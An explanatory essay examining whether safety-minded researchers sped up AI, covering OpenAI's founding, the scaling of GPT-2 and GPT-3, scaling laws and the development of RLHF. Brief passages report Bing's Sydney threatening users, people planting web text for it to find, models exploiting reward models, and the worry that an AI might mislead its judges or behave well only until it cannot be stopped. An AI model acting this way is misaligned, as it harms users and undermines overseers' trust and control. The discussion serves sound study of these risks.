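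The board used its formal power once, in November 2023, when Toner, Sutskever and two other directors removed Altman as chief executive. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that his company had prepared to hire Altman and other employees if necessary. Sutskever changed his mind, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. The directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but they would have had little left to govern if the staff had moved to Microsoft.

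### Would there have been an OpenAI without the fear?

If OpenAI hadn't existed, most of its founding researchers would have stayed in AI. They would probably have done similar research for Google, DeepMind or Facebook, and a few would have remained at universities. Sutskever kept changing his mind about leaving Google, and Brockman got a firm yes from him only at the last minute. DeepMind had offered John Schulman about $250,000 a year, and Facebook had talked to Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million.

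The researchers who joined OpenAI might even have worked faster at Google for a while. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks. OpenAI had 600. AI progress depends on computing power, so it seems unlikely that moving talented people from Google to OpenAI sped it up much. OpenAI did publish useful methods, and Sutskever noted that DeepMind had used one of them to train simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk in early 2018 that a laboratory too poor to compete might only be helping Google "for free". Any acceleration by then was probably small.

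Without fear of dangerous AI, a second laboratory devoted to AGI might not have been founded. Altman testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google's lead made it look hopeless. An investor looking only for profit would have had even less reason to try in 2015. Facebook had the money but showed much less interest in AGI, while Microsoft was still looking for a way into the field. Musk was also essential, for his money and his contacts at Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you," Altman texted him in 2023, according to Fortune (2026). Altman was trying to placate him at the time, but the emails from 2015 support the point.

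Fear seems to have mattered more to OpenAI's founding than to DeepMind's, where the founders already wanted to build AGI for its own sake. Musk might have entered AI even without fearing extinction, since he wanted to be important in every major industry and Tesla needed AI for its cars. But those motives would more likely have led to a research department at a car company than to a non-profit trying to build AGI. Without the fear of extinction, DeepMind would probably have gone several more years without an equally ambitious independent rival.

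The race intensified immediately. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" for his recruits, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. For the first two years, though, the rivals competed mainly for researchers and for victories at games, and neither had a product that made other companies hurry. OpenAI affected the pace of AI more later, through language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some of the people who pushed hardest for those models were on its safety team.

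## Did safety-minded researchers speed up the scaling of language models?

OpenAI's language models began as a side project outside its safety team. In 2017 the researcher Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that it also learned to track whether a review was favourable. A year later he and Ilya Sutskever built GPT-1 using the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. A transformer compares each word in a passage with the others and runs efficiently on many chips at once. According to Longterm Wiki, GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

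GPT-1 got little attention outside OpenAI, but Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Dario Amodei, who ran the safety team, pushed the company to scale up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, largely by arguing that this would help alignment research. Around 2018, Amodei also wrote a long, unreleased document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly that scaling matters far more than clever design.

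### Why a safety team wanted bigger models

In 2017 Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better, without having to define a good backflip. They hoped to teach an AI human values in the same way, but a program that controls a simulated body can't understand a question such as whether it would be all right to lie to a patient. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", but GPT-1 was far too weak for that.

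Geoffrey Irving, also on the safety team, had proposed having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, a method that also requires systems that can argue. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) quotes Irving recalling that the team struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger".

This is a good reason for safety researchers to have a large model, but a poor reason to build the first one. They could have waited for Google to build one, though Google might not have let them study it. Amodei had a separate argument for going first. According to Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), he told colleagues that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it would have time to make the model safe. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Such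 a lead helps only if the leader uses the time to work on safety and rivals don't hurry to catch up.

The safety team didn't all agree on scaling. Mallaby names Amodei, Irving and Christiano as the people whose aggressive scaling set off the race. But Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes he opposed it inside the company. Ngo looked for public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there and found none, so outsiders who respected Christiano could easily have assumed that he approved.

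### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up, which was an easy way to filter out junk. The model could write several paragraphs of more or less coherent text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full one, warning that people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

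Withholding the trained model did almost nothing to slow AI development, because OpenAI had still shared the method, which was what a rival needed. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. That same month, Nvidia announced a model of the same type with more than five times as many parameters.

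The staged release was much more effective as publicity, whether or not OpenAI meant it that way. Newspapers reported that a laboratory had built an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers called the staged release a stunt. But DeepMind, the competitor that mattered most to OpenAI, paid relatively little attention even to GPT-2, according to Ngo, who worked there at the time. He says this was because its senior people were scientists looking for new algorithms, and GPT-2 was more a feat of engineering.

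GPT-2 probably did more to speed up AI by helping OpenAI secure an investment from Microsoft. Hao reports that Bill Gates doubted Microsoft's plan to invest in OpenAI, and that OpenAI's game-playing programs and robotic hand hadn't changed his mind. In April 2019 researchers showed him an improved GPT-2 that could summarise documents and answer some questions, and he dropped his resistance. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Gates saw this version in a private demonstration, so the fuss over the public release can't have done much to change his mind.

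### Ten thousand chips

Part of Microsoft's investment was a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. According to Hao, researchers at the time considered a model large if it needed a few dozen chips, but Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once. Some colleagues doubted that it would work, and others preferred to scale up gradually and learn from each step. Amodei got his way because powerful allies supported him for other reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

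The result was GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Gwern, calls it the largest neural network anyone had trained, by more than a factor of ten. The gains from size continued, though most people, including Gwern, had expected them to tail off. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples typed into it. Hage's *Scaling Hypothesis* mentions that it could do simple arithmetic, which nobody had taught it, and cites an estimate that training cost about $4.6 million. OpenAI never published the trained model. It sold access instead, which brought in revenue and let it cut off abusive users.

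### The scaling laws

OpenAI had unusually good grounds for expecting a bigger model to be better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured the *loss* of each. Loss is a measure of bad prediction. It is low when a model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. They found that loss falls as a power of each of three quantities, as long as the other two are not holding the model back:

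- L = (a / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L = (b / D)^0.095, where D is the amount of training text
- L = (c / C)^0.050, where C is the computing power used for training, if the developer divides it in the best way

Here a, b and c are constants. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95.

Doubling a model's size cut its loss by only 5%. The result was exciting because the same curve held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of bending, while details such as the number of layers hardly mattered. By the same formula, going from the size of GPT-2 to that of GPT-3 cuts the loss by about 30%. A company could now estimate, before spending the money, how much better a larger model would predict text, though not which new abilities would come with the better predictions.

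Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should put most of any extra computing power into larger models. With ten times the computing power, they should use about five times the parameters and less than twice the text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the advice was wrong and that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. So for two years, companies that followed the paper built models that were too big for the text they trained on and wasted some of the computing power they had rushed to buy.

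Ngo thinks publishing the paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible. He originally cited it as an example of Amodei being unwilling to hold back even work that would obviously accelerate the field. Readers of *What just happened?* objected. One pointed to evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the charge, although he still doesn't see how a paper could come out against the wishes of the person who led the team. The evidence on both sides is thin. According to the paper's note on contributions, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research and Amodei provided guidance.

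This argument is also weaker because the basic discovery was already public. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar power laws for language and other domains. OpenAI extended them to transformers and a far wider range of sizes, and then acted on them.

### Irving goes to DeepMind

Irving left OpenAI in October 2019 for DeepMind, where the few people who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to come from agents that learned to act in simulated worlds. Ngo remembers Jan Leike, another safety researcher, telling DeepMind's safety team that year that AGI might be about six years away, for reasons similar to Amodei's. Shane Legg was almost the only other person at the company who was sympathetic. Demis Hassabis thought language was of limited use to a system with no experience of the physical world.

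Irving disagreed, and he reproduced for his new colleagues a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough". It argued that people experience the world and that their writing contains what they learn from it. He also knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Mallaby writes that Irving couldn't say so explicitly but conveyed that DeepMind needed to do better, and that his arrival "tipped the balance".

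In 2020 Irving and his colleague Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which had 280 billion parameters. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced Gopher in December 2021, and DeepMind filed the page under "Responsibility & Safety". Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher was significantly more accurate than existing models of its kind on many tasks, especially questions about specialised subjects. Irving then led work on a chatbot called Sparrow.

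Irving's move to DeepMind is the clearest case of a safety researcher intensifying the race, since he brought OpenAI's belief in scaling to its main rival. But DeepMind would soon have learned the value of scaling anyway. GPT-3 came out seven months after Irving arrived, and Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of it. DeepMind trained Gopher in the last two months of 2020. Without Irving, it would probably have started months later, as other laboratories did after seeing GPT-3.

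Irving later moved to the British government's AI Security Institute. Ngo quotes his explanation that technical safety work in companies improves safety but also "speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". Irving had hoped the benefits would be larger. He still thinks the arguments for such work are often correct, but felt uneasy living with them day to day.

### Would someone else have done it?

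Hao writes that the race to scale "could only ever have arisen from the one place it actually did", OpenAI, because only OpenAI combined billionaire founders, a peculiar ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. A Chinese AI researcher told her that nobody in China would have given a team $1 billion for a technology without a clear account of what it was for.

Ngo, who is no defender of OpenAI, replies that she doesn't take Moore's law seriously enough. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which keeps making the same calculation cheaper. The fall in the cost of training a GPT-2 supports him. The Brown graduates' copy took about $50,000 worth of computing in 2019. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, trained an equivalent for $672. If the cost of training a GPT-3 had fallen as fast, from $4.6 million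 in 2020, a university group could have trained one by 2025 for about $60,000. Without GPT-3, the cost would have fallen more slowly, because the boom in language models paid for much of the improvement in chips and software, but somebody would still have tried training one eventually.

That refutes the "only ever" claim, but it shows little about the years around 2020. Google could easily have afforded $4.6 million and hadn't spent it on a model like GPT-3. It lacked the conviction, and cheaper chips only reduce how much conviction a company needs. A better test of whether safety-minded researchers sped up scaling is what other companies were already building.

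| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 340 million |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion |
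| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |

In the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, the size of the largest model in the table grew about elevenfold. At that rate, somebody would have reached the size of GPT-3 around February 2021, only nine months after OpenAI did. But nine months underestimates the speedup, because GPT-2 helped start the trend. Nvidia's large 2019 model, for example, was a scaled-up GPT-2.

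If GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not been built, Google would have been the company most likely to scale up language models. By late 2019, its search engine already used BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, which made it good at interpreting queries but not at writing. Google also had a chatbot, Meena, that could write. Noam Shazeer, who worked on Meena and had helped invent the transformer, wrote a memo predicting that language models would one day dominate the world's computing. His belief in scaling did not depend on fear of AI. Google's executives were less keen. They kept Meena and its successor, LaMDA, from the public, and Hao reports that they turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model.

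If OpenAI had never scaled up its language models, a delay of one to three years in reaching something like GPT-3 seems plausible. LaMDA is evidence for a shorter delay, and the reluctance of Google's executives is evidence for a longer one. A company starting in 2022 would have made up some of that time later, because it would have had better chips and could have scaled up in larger steps.

The safety team accounts for a smaller share of the speedup. Sutskever, Radford, Brockman and Altman all had reasons to scale that didn't depend on alignment, so without Amodei's team OpenAI would most likely have scaled more gradually, as some of his colleagues wanted. That might have delayed OpenAI by a year. Critics who blame the safety movement for the whole speedup also have to hold it responsible for OpenAI's existence.

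Even GPT-3 didn't set off an all-out race. Hao reports that researchers at Google and Facebook recognized its importance and asked for more computing power, but that their bosses mostly said no until ChatGPT came out two years later.

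## Did training on human feedback make chatbots a commercial product?

OpenAI put ChatGPT online for free in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and they couldn't recall a consumer application that had grown faster. Developers had been able to pay for GPT-3 since 2020, but it hadn't set off a similar surge in use. Between the two releases, OpenAI had improved its base model, given it a simple chat page, and trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method its safety researchers had developed. How much the AI safety movement helped turn language models into a mass-market product depends on how much of ChatGPT's growth came from RLHF rather than from the chat page or the better base model.

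### How RLHF works

RLHF is useful for tasks that people find easier to judge than to define. Developers usually start with a model that has had some supervised fine-tuning, then go through three steps.

They start by collecting comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a paid labeller picks the better one.

Next they train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the labellers' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. For each comparison, the training algorithm tries to reduce this loss:

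loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ turns any number d into the probability 1 / (1 + e^−d). So σ of the difference in scores is the probability the reward model assigns to the labeller's choice.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the labeller prefers an answer that gives times for soft and hard eggs to one that lists more questions about eggs. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1, which gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the difference is −1, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. In both cases the algorithm raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, but the adjustment is nearly three times as large when the reward model has the order wrong.

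In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developers want the highest possible average of:

r(answer) − β × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty for a change. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model has moved from the starting model. The penalty is needed because a reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that maximises the score alone may exploit them, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If labellers tend to prefer long answers, for example, the model may learn to ramble. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely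 loses 0.3 points, and one that has become a million times as likely loses 1.4. The model will therefore adopt a strange answer only if it scores much better than an ordinary one.

### From Atari to summaries

Paul Christiano first wrote about training on human feedback in 2015. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried it on Atari games and simulated robots, including one that learned to do a backflip. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg. People with no special expertise gave the feedback by comparing short clips. The system learned to play without access to the game's score, and it needed feedback on less than 1% of what it did. People could teach it complicated new behaviours in about an hour.

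The low cost was the important result, because most machine learning researchers Christiano had talked to thought training an AI on human judgements would be far too expensive. He had considered using simulated judgements instead, but Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that an experiment with real people would be more persuasive.

A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), combined this kind of feedback with imitation. Giving feedback is easier than providing examples to imitate, because people only have to recognise a good result rather than perform the task well themselves. A system that copies a person perfectly does no better than that person. These are the main reasons to expect feedback to beat imitation, and they later became central to the argument about ChatGPT.

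Moving the method to language took longer than Christiano had planned. He and Alec Radford built a prototype in 2017 with an older type of network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team, which got the method working two years later. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained a reward model on labellers' choices of the best of four responses and added the penalty for moving too far from the original model.

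After Irving left, Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the team trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation and then by feedback. People preferred their summaries to those of much larger models trained by imitation alone. Christiano thought the method now looked ready to use in products. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky liked the paper. According to a reader's comment on *What just happened?*, he was happy that the team had realised the method would break down if pushed too hard, and had measured how much.

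### InstructGPT

Summarizing is a narrow task, but OpenAI's customers asked GPT-3 for many kinds of text, including stories and business ideas. OpenAI's alignment team therefore applied RLHF to the full range of requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the resulting models InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

OpenAI started from GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. The supervised fine-tuning used example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models, so a single ranking gave up to 36 comparisons between pairs of answers. The reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts from customers, without human answers.

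Labellers compared the largest InstructGPT with several other models of the same size. The last column below shows their preferences as a gap in reward, calculated by using the reward model's formula in reverse.

| InstructGPT compared with | Labellers preferred InstructGPT | Implied gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt | 71% | 0.9 |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers | 73% | 1.0 |
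| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN, a public set of language tasks | 78% | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0, another public set | 79% | 1.3 |

On this scale, imitation accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.7 points between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and feedback for the remaining 1.0. The conversion is rough, since it implies that a good prompt worked slightly better than supervised fine-tuning, whereas Ouyang and colleagues found the opposite when they tested both on the same model. Still, feedback seems to have contributed at least as much as imitation.

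The improvement also required little computing. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning took 60. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day.) Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two stages together added less than 2%. The team concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done. This gave any company selling a language model a commercial reason to invest in alignment, as well as a safety reason.

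The gains in safety were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful. Without that instruction it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. OpenAI had prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm during training, and InstructGPT mostly became better at following instructions.

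### Did a small model beat a large one?

Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo uses this result against the view that imitation would have worked nearly as well as feedback, but he wrongly adds that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. The mistake may come from the chart he refers to, which uses a supervised 175-billion-parameter model as its baseline. Ouyang and colleagues claim that their small model beat plain GPT-3, with or without a helpful prompt.

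The correction matters because the small InstructGPT had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Its result shows that the two together can help users more than a hundredfold increase in size, but not how much each contributed. The 73% in the table is better evidence for Ngo's argument because it compares feedback with imitation in models of the same size.

Beth Barnes, founder of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also objects that OpenAI trained InstructGPT to please labellers and then asked labellers how good it was. The result therefore probably exaggerates how much other people would like the model. Ngo first replied that this didn't change his point much, but later accepted that allowing for it could make the hundredfold figure much smaller.

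OpenAI had partly tested for this. It hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models also correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had been trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. So InstructGPT hadn't just learned the quirks of 40 individuals. But the second group came from the same contracting firms, and customers may not want the same things as people paid to compare answers. For example, OpenAI had told its labellers to reward humility, and suspected that this was why InstructGPT sometimes hedged even when a question had a clear answer. Barnes's objection makes the numbers weaker evidence but doesn't refute them.

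### WebGPT and ChatGPT

ChatGPT's other predecessor was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, was working on it by 2021. He had developed PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, and had helped Amodei write his early agenda for safety research. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman made a case for treating WebGPT as an alignment project, roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Another member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team says he told everyone involved that this was a poor argument.

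WebGPT already answered questions and had been trained with RLHF, but its browsing was unreliable. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and used ideas from InstructGPT. So safety-minded researchers worked on both projects that led to ChatGPT, though Schulman was also simply interested in reinforcement learning and making useful things.

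### Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant

DeepMind and Anthropic were building similar chatbots. Irving's team at DeepMind presented its chatbot, Sparrow, as alignment research, and the work later helped with Gemini, Google's main family of models. *What just happened?* quotes Demis Hassabis admitting that he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. He concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

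Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had the stated goal of training an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers argued that alignment research had mostly been speculative or confined to small problems because there was no general-purpose AI to study, and that with large language models, the field no longer had this excuse. In 2022 they published a paper on training such an assistant with RLHF.

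Ngo points out that Anthropic was creating an assistant in order to have something to make safe, not making an existing assistant safer. He finds it absurd to call this tackling alignment directly, since the assistant was a forerunner of Claude, now Anthropic's main product. The researchers did have a scientific reason to build it, because testing whether a method makes an assistant honest requires an assistant. But the same reason could be given for building almost any new AI system, so it doesn't show that the work was alignment research rather than product development.

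By the end of 2022, three companies had trained chatbots with RLHF, and people who gave safety as a reason for their work had important roles in all three projects.

### Christiano's case for the research

Christiano publicly defended his work about two months after ChatGPT came out. He had long thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people often can't tell whether an action will turn out well, and an AI might behave well only until it was too powerful to stop.

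Christiano hoped to deal with these problems through more ambitious methods, such as Irving's debates between AI systems, or giving human judges AI assistants to help with questions they couldn't answer alone. All of these methods needed an AI that could learn from expensive human judgements, so he wanted to get the basic version working first. He also thought that researchers would learn more from building RLHF and watching it fail than from arguing about how it might fail, and that few people would be interested in fixing the flaws of a method nobody had tried.

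Some safety researchers objected that RLHF covers up problems by teaching a model to avoid doing anything that looks bad. Christiano answered that researchers could still study models trained without it, and that RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of an AI misleading the people who judge it. Others thought that training a model to imitate people was safer than having it search for whatever earns a high score. Christiano suspected that this was false if the two models were equally useful, but he wasn't sure. He also disliked the idea of slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code so that voters would keep hating taxes.

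Christiano acknowledged a serious weakness in his case. The team did RLHF early to get an early start on the methods that would come after it, but most of those didn't work well on models like GPT-3. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on work that suited smaller models. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that, roughly speaking, "this next thing never came". He adds that the team's series of papers differs very little from what a far-sighted researcher would have done solely to make AI more capable.

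The commercial benefits of RLHF arrived early, but most of the planned safety benefits didn't. The original bet wasn't foolish, because in 2017 nobody knew how large a model the debate technique would need. But the research now has to be judged largely on the effects of RLHF alone, so Christiano's defence depends a good deal on his other claim, that it made little difference to the business of AI.

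### The argument over ChatGPT

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitation worked nearly as well and that developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder tricks. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI trained it to talk to ordinary users instead of developers, made it easy to try, and released it when most people had no idea how good language models had become. He expected that a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

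Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this. As far as he could see, RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that it would have been much harder to get the same behaviour by training on written examples, especially to stop a model from saying offensive things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. He said they had answered that, if so, researchers who wanted to make AI more capable would already be working on it.

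Habryka and Christiano both overstated their cases. Habryka was wrong to treat feedback as almost the only change between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, because OpenAI had also improved the underlying model and used supervised fine-tuning. Christiano's "nearly as well" is hard to reconcile with the InstructGPT experiment, in which labellers preferred the answers of the model trained on feedback to those of the model trained by imitation almost three times out of four. He could reply that OpenAI had only about 13,000 prompts with example answers, and that a company relying on imitation would have paid for more. He could also reply that labellers' preferences don't show how many people would have stopped using the slightly worse chatbot.

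### Two versions of GPT-3.5

Two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022 come close to a direct test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better, but only modestly. One LessWrong user, however, had tried several conversations with text-davinci-002 and found it unimpressive, but quickly felt that ChatGPT was much better at dialogue when he tried it on the day it came out.

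Neither observation settles much. OpenAI said that it might train different models on different data, so the two models may have differed in more than reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, through a simpler method in which OpenAI asked reviewers to rate the model's answers and then trained it to imitate those they rated highest. If the two models were nearly equal, OpenAI could have done without reinforcement learning, but it might still have needed people's ratings. Christiano and Habryka were partly arguing about different things, since "RLHF" can mean the whole practice of training on human ratings or only the final reinforcement learning step.

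OpenAI released text-davinci-003 a few days before ChatGPT. The public therefore got the new training method and the free chat page at almost the same time, which makes its reaction even harder to interpret.

### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and it could become hostile and threaten users. The blogger Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as strong evidence that RLHF had made chatbots commercially viable. He thought Microsoft had used the next best method and got a product it couldn't sell, unlike OpenAI, which had used RLHF.

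One participant replied that Microsoft had done the training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, for instance, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA didn't, even though neither had been through RLHF. Gwern pointed to another difference, which was that Sydney could read web pages and some users deliberately put text online for it to find. Habryka doubted that poor data explained everything and noted that people had spent weeks trying to provoke ChatGPT, with much less dramatic results.

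Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF because the claim that Microsoft didn't use RLHF on it started as a guess, though in *What just happened?* Ngo states it as fact. The episode still shows why average quality is the wrong measure for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. Two models can answer ordinary questions equally well while one occasionally threatens a journalist. Another participant in the discussion suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only slightly but do a lot to prevent terrible ones. If so, the modest gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on ordinary tasks would understate how much RLHF mattered commercially.

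### Character.AI and Hassabis's remark

Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters, was already popular when Christiano and Habryka had their argument. It seemed to rely mainly on prompts and on training with role-play dialogues, which suggests that people will use a chatbot built largely on imitation. But outsiders didn't know whether it had also used RLHF. Invented characters can also make remarks that would be unacceptable from a general assistant, so Character.AI's success is weaker evidence about products like ChatGPT.

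Hassabis's remark about Sparrow seems to favour Habryka. Hassabis ran a rival company and had expected the method to fail, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits. But he was comparing RLHF with raw networks, which he said were "not that compelling to talk to", and Christiano would agree. Christiano claimed that supervised fine-tuning could have fixed most of the problem, which Hassabis didn't address.

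Google's LaMDA could hold a conversation in 2021 without RLHF, so training by imitation was enough to make a working chatbot. But Google's executives kept it from the public. OpenAI was smaller and had less of a reputation to lose, so it might well have released a chatbot that behaved somewhat worse than ChatGPT. RLHF was therefore probably not essential for a popular chatbot. It made one safer to release, which probably mattered most to large companies that feared embarrassment.

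### Who else would have done it?

Christiano thought that other people would have developed RLHF once it was commercially important, and that Schulman in particular would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and done "this or something else equally good". Habryka answered that Schulman was a poor example, because he cared about safety too. Habryka looked for a team that had developed RLHF independently of Christiano's circle and couldn't find one. Anthropic had a team, but many of its members came from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow has the same problem, since Irving, who worked on it, had led the first language work at OpenAI.

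Other researchers, however, were working on the same techniques. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier papers, beginning in 2016, that had used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story generation. Several groups, including the Google researchers behind FLAN, had also trained models to follow instructions by having them imitate example answers. Those groups used public collections of tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This helps explain why GPT-3 did worse after training on FLAN than on the contractors' answers.

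Without the safety researchers, somebody would still have had to collect good examples of what users wanted, and then notice that ratings improved the model further. Customers' complaints would have guided a company selling access to a language model. Given a model as good as GPT-3.5, a popular chatbot trained mainly by imitation seems likely within a year of ChatGPT's actual release, and RLHF would probably have followed soon after. On that guess, the work on RLHF brought the first mass-market chatbot forward by a few months to a year. This estimate leaves out whatever the same people did to speed up the base model, which Christiano himself considers the better argument against safety researchers at OpenAI.

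### Human feedback since ChatGPT

Developers have since found ways to omit parts of the original method, and *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several. In direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, the developer adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves, without training a separate reward model. Another method uses only a judgement of whether each answer is desirable, instead of comparisons.

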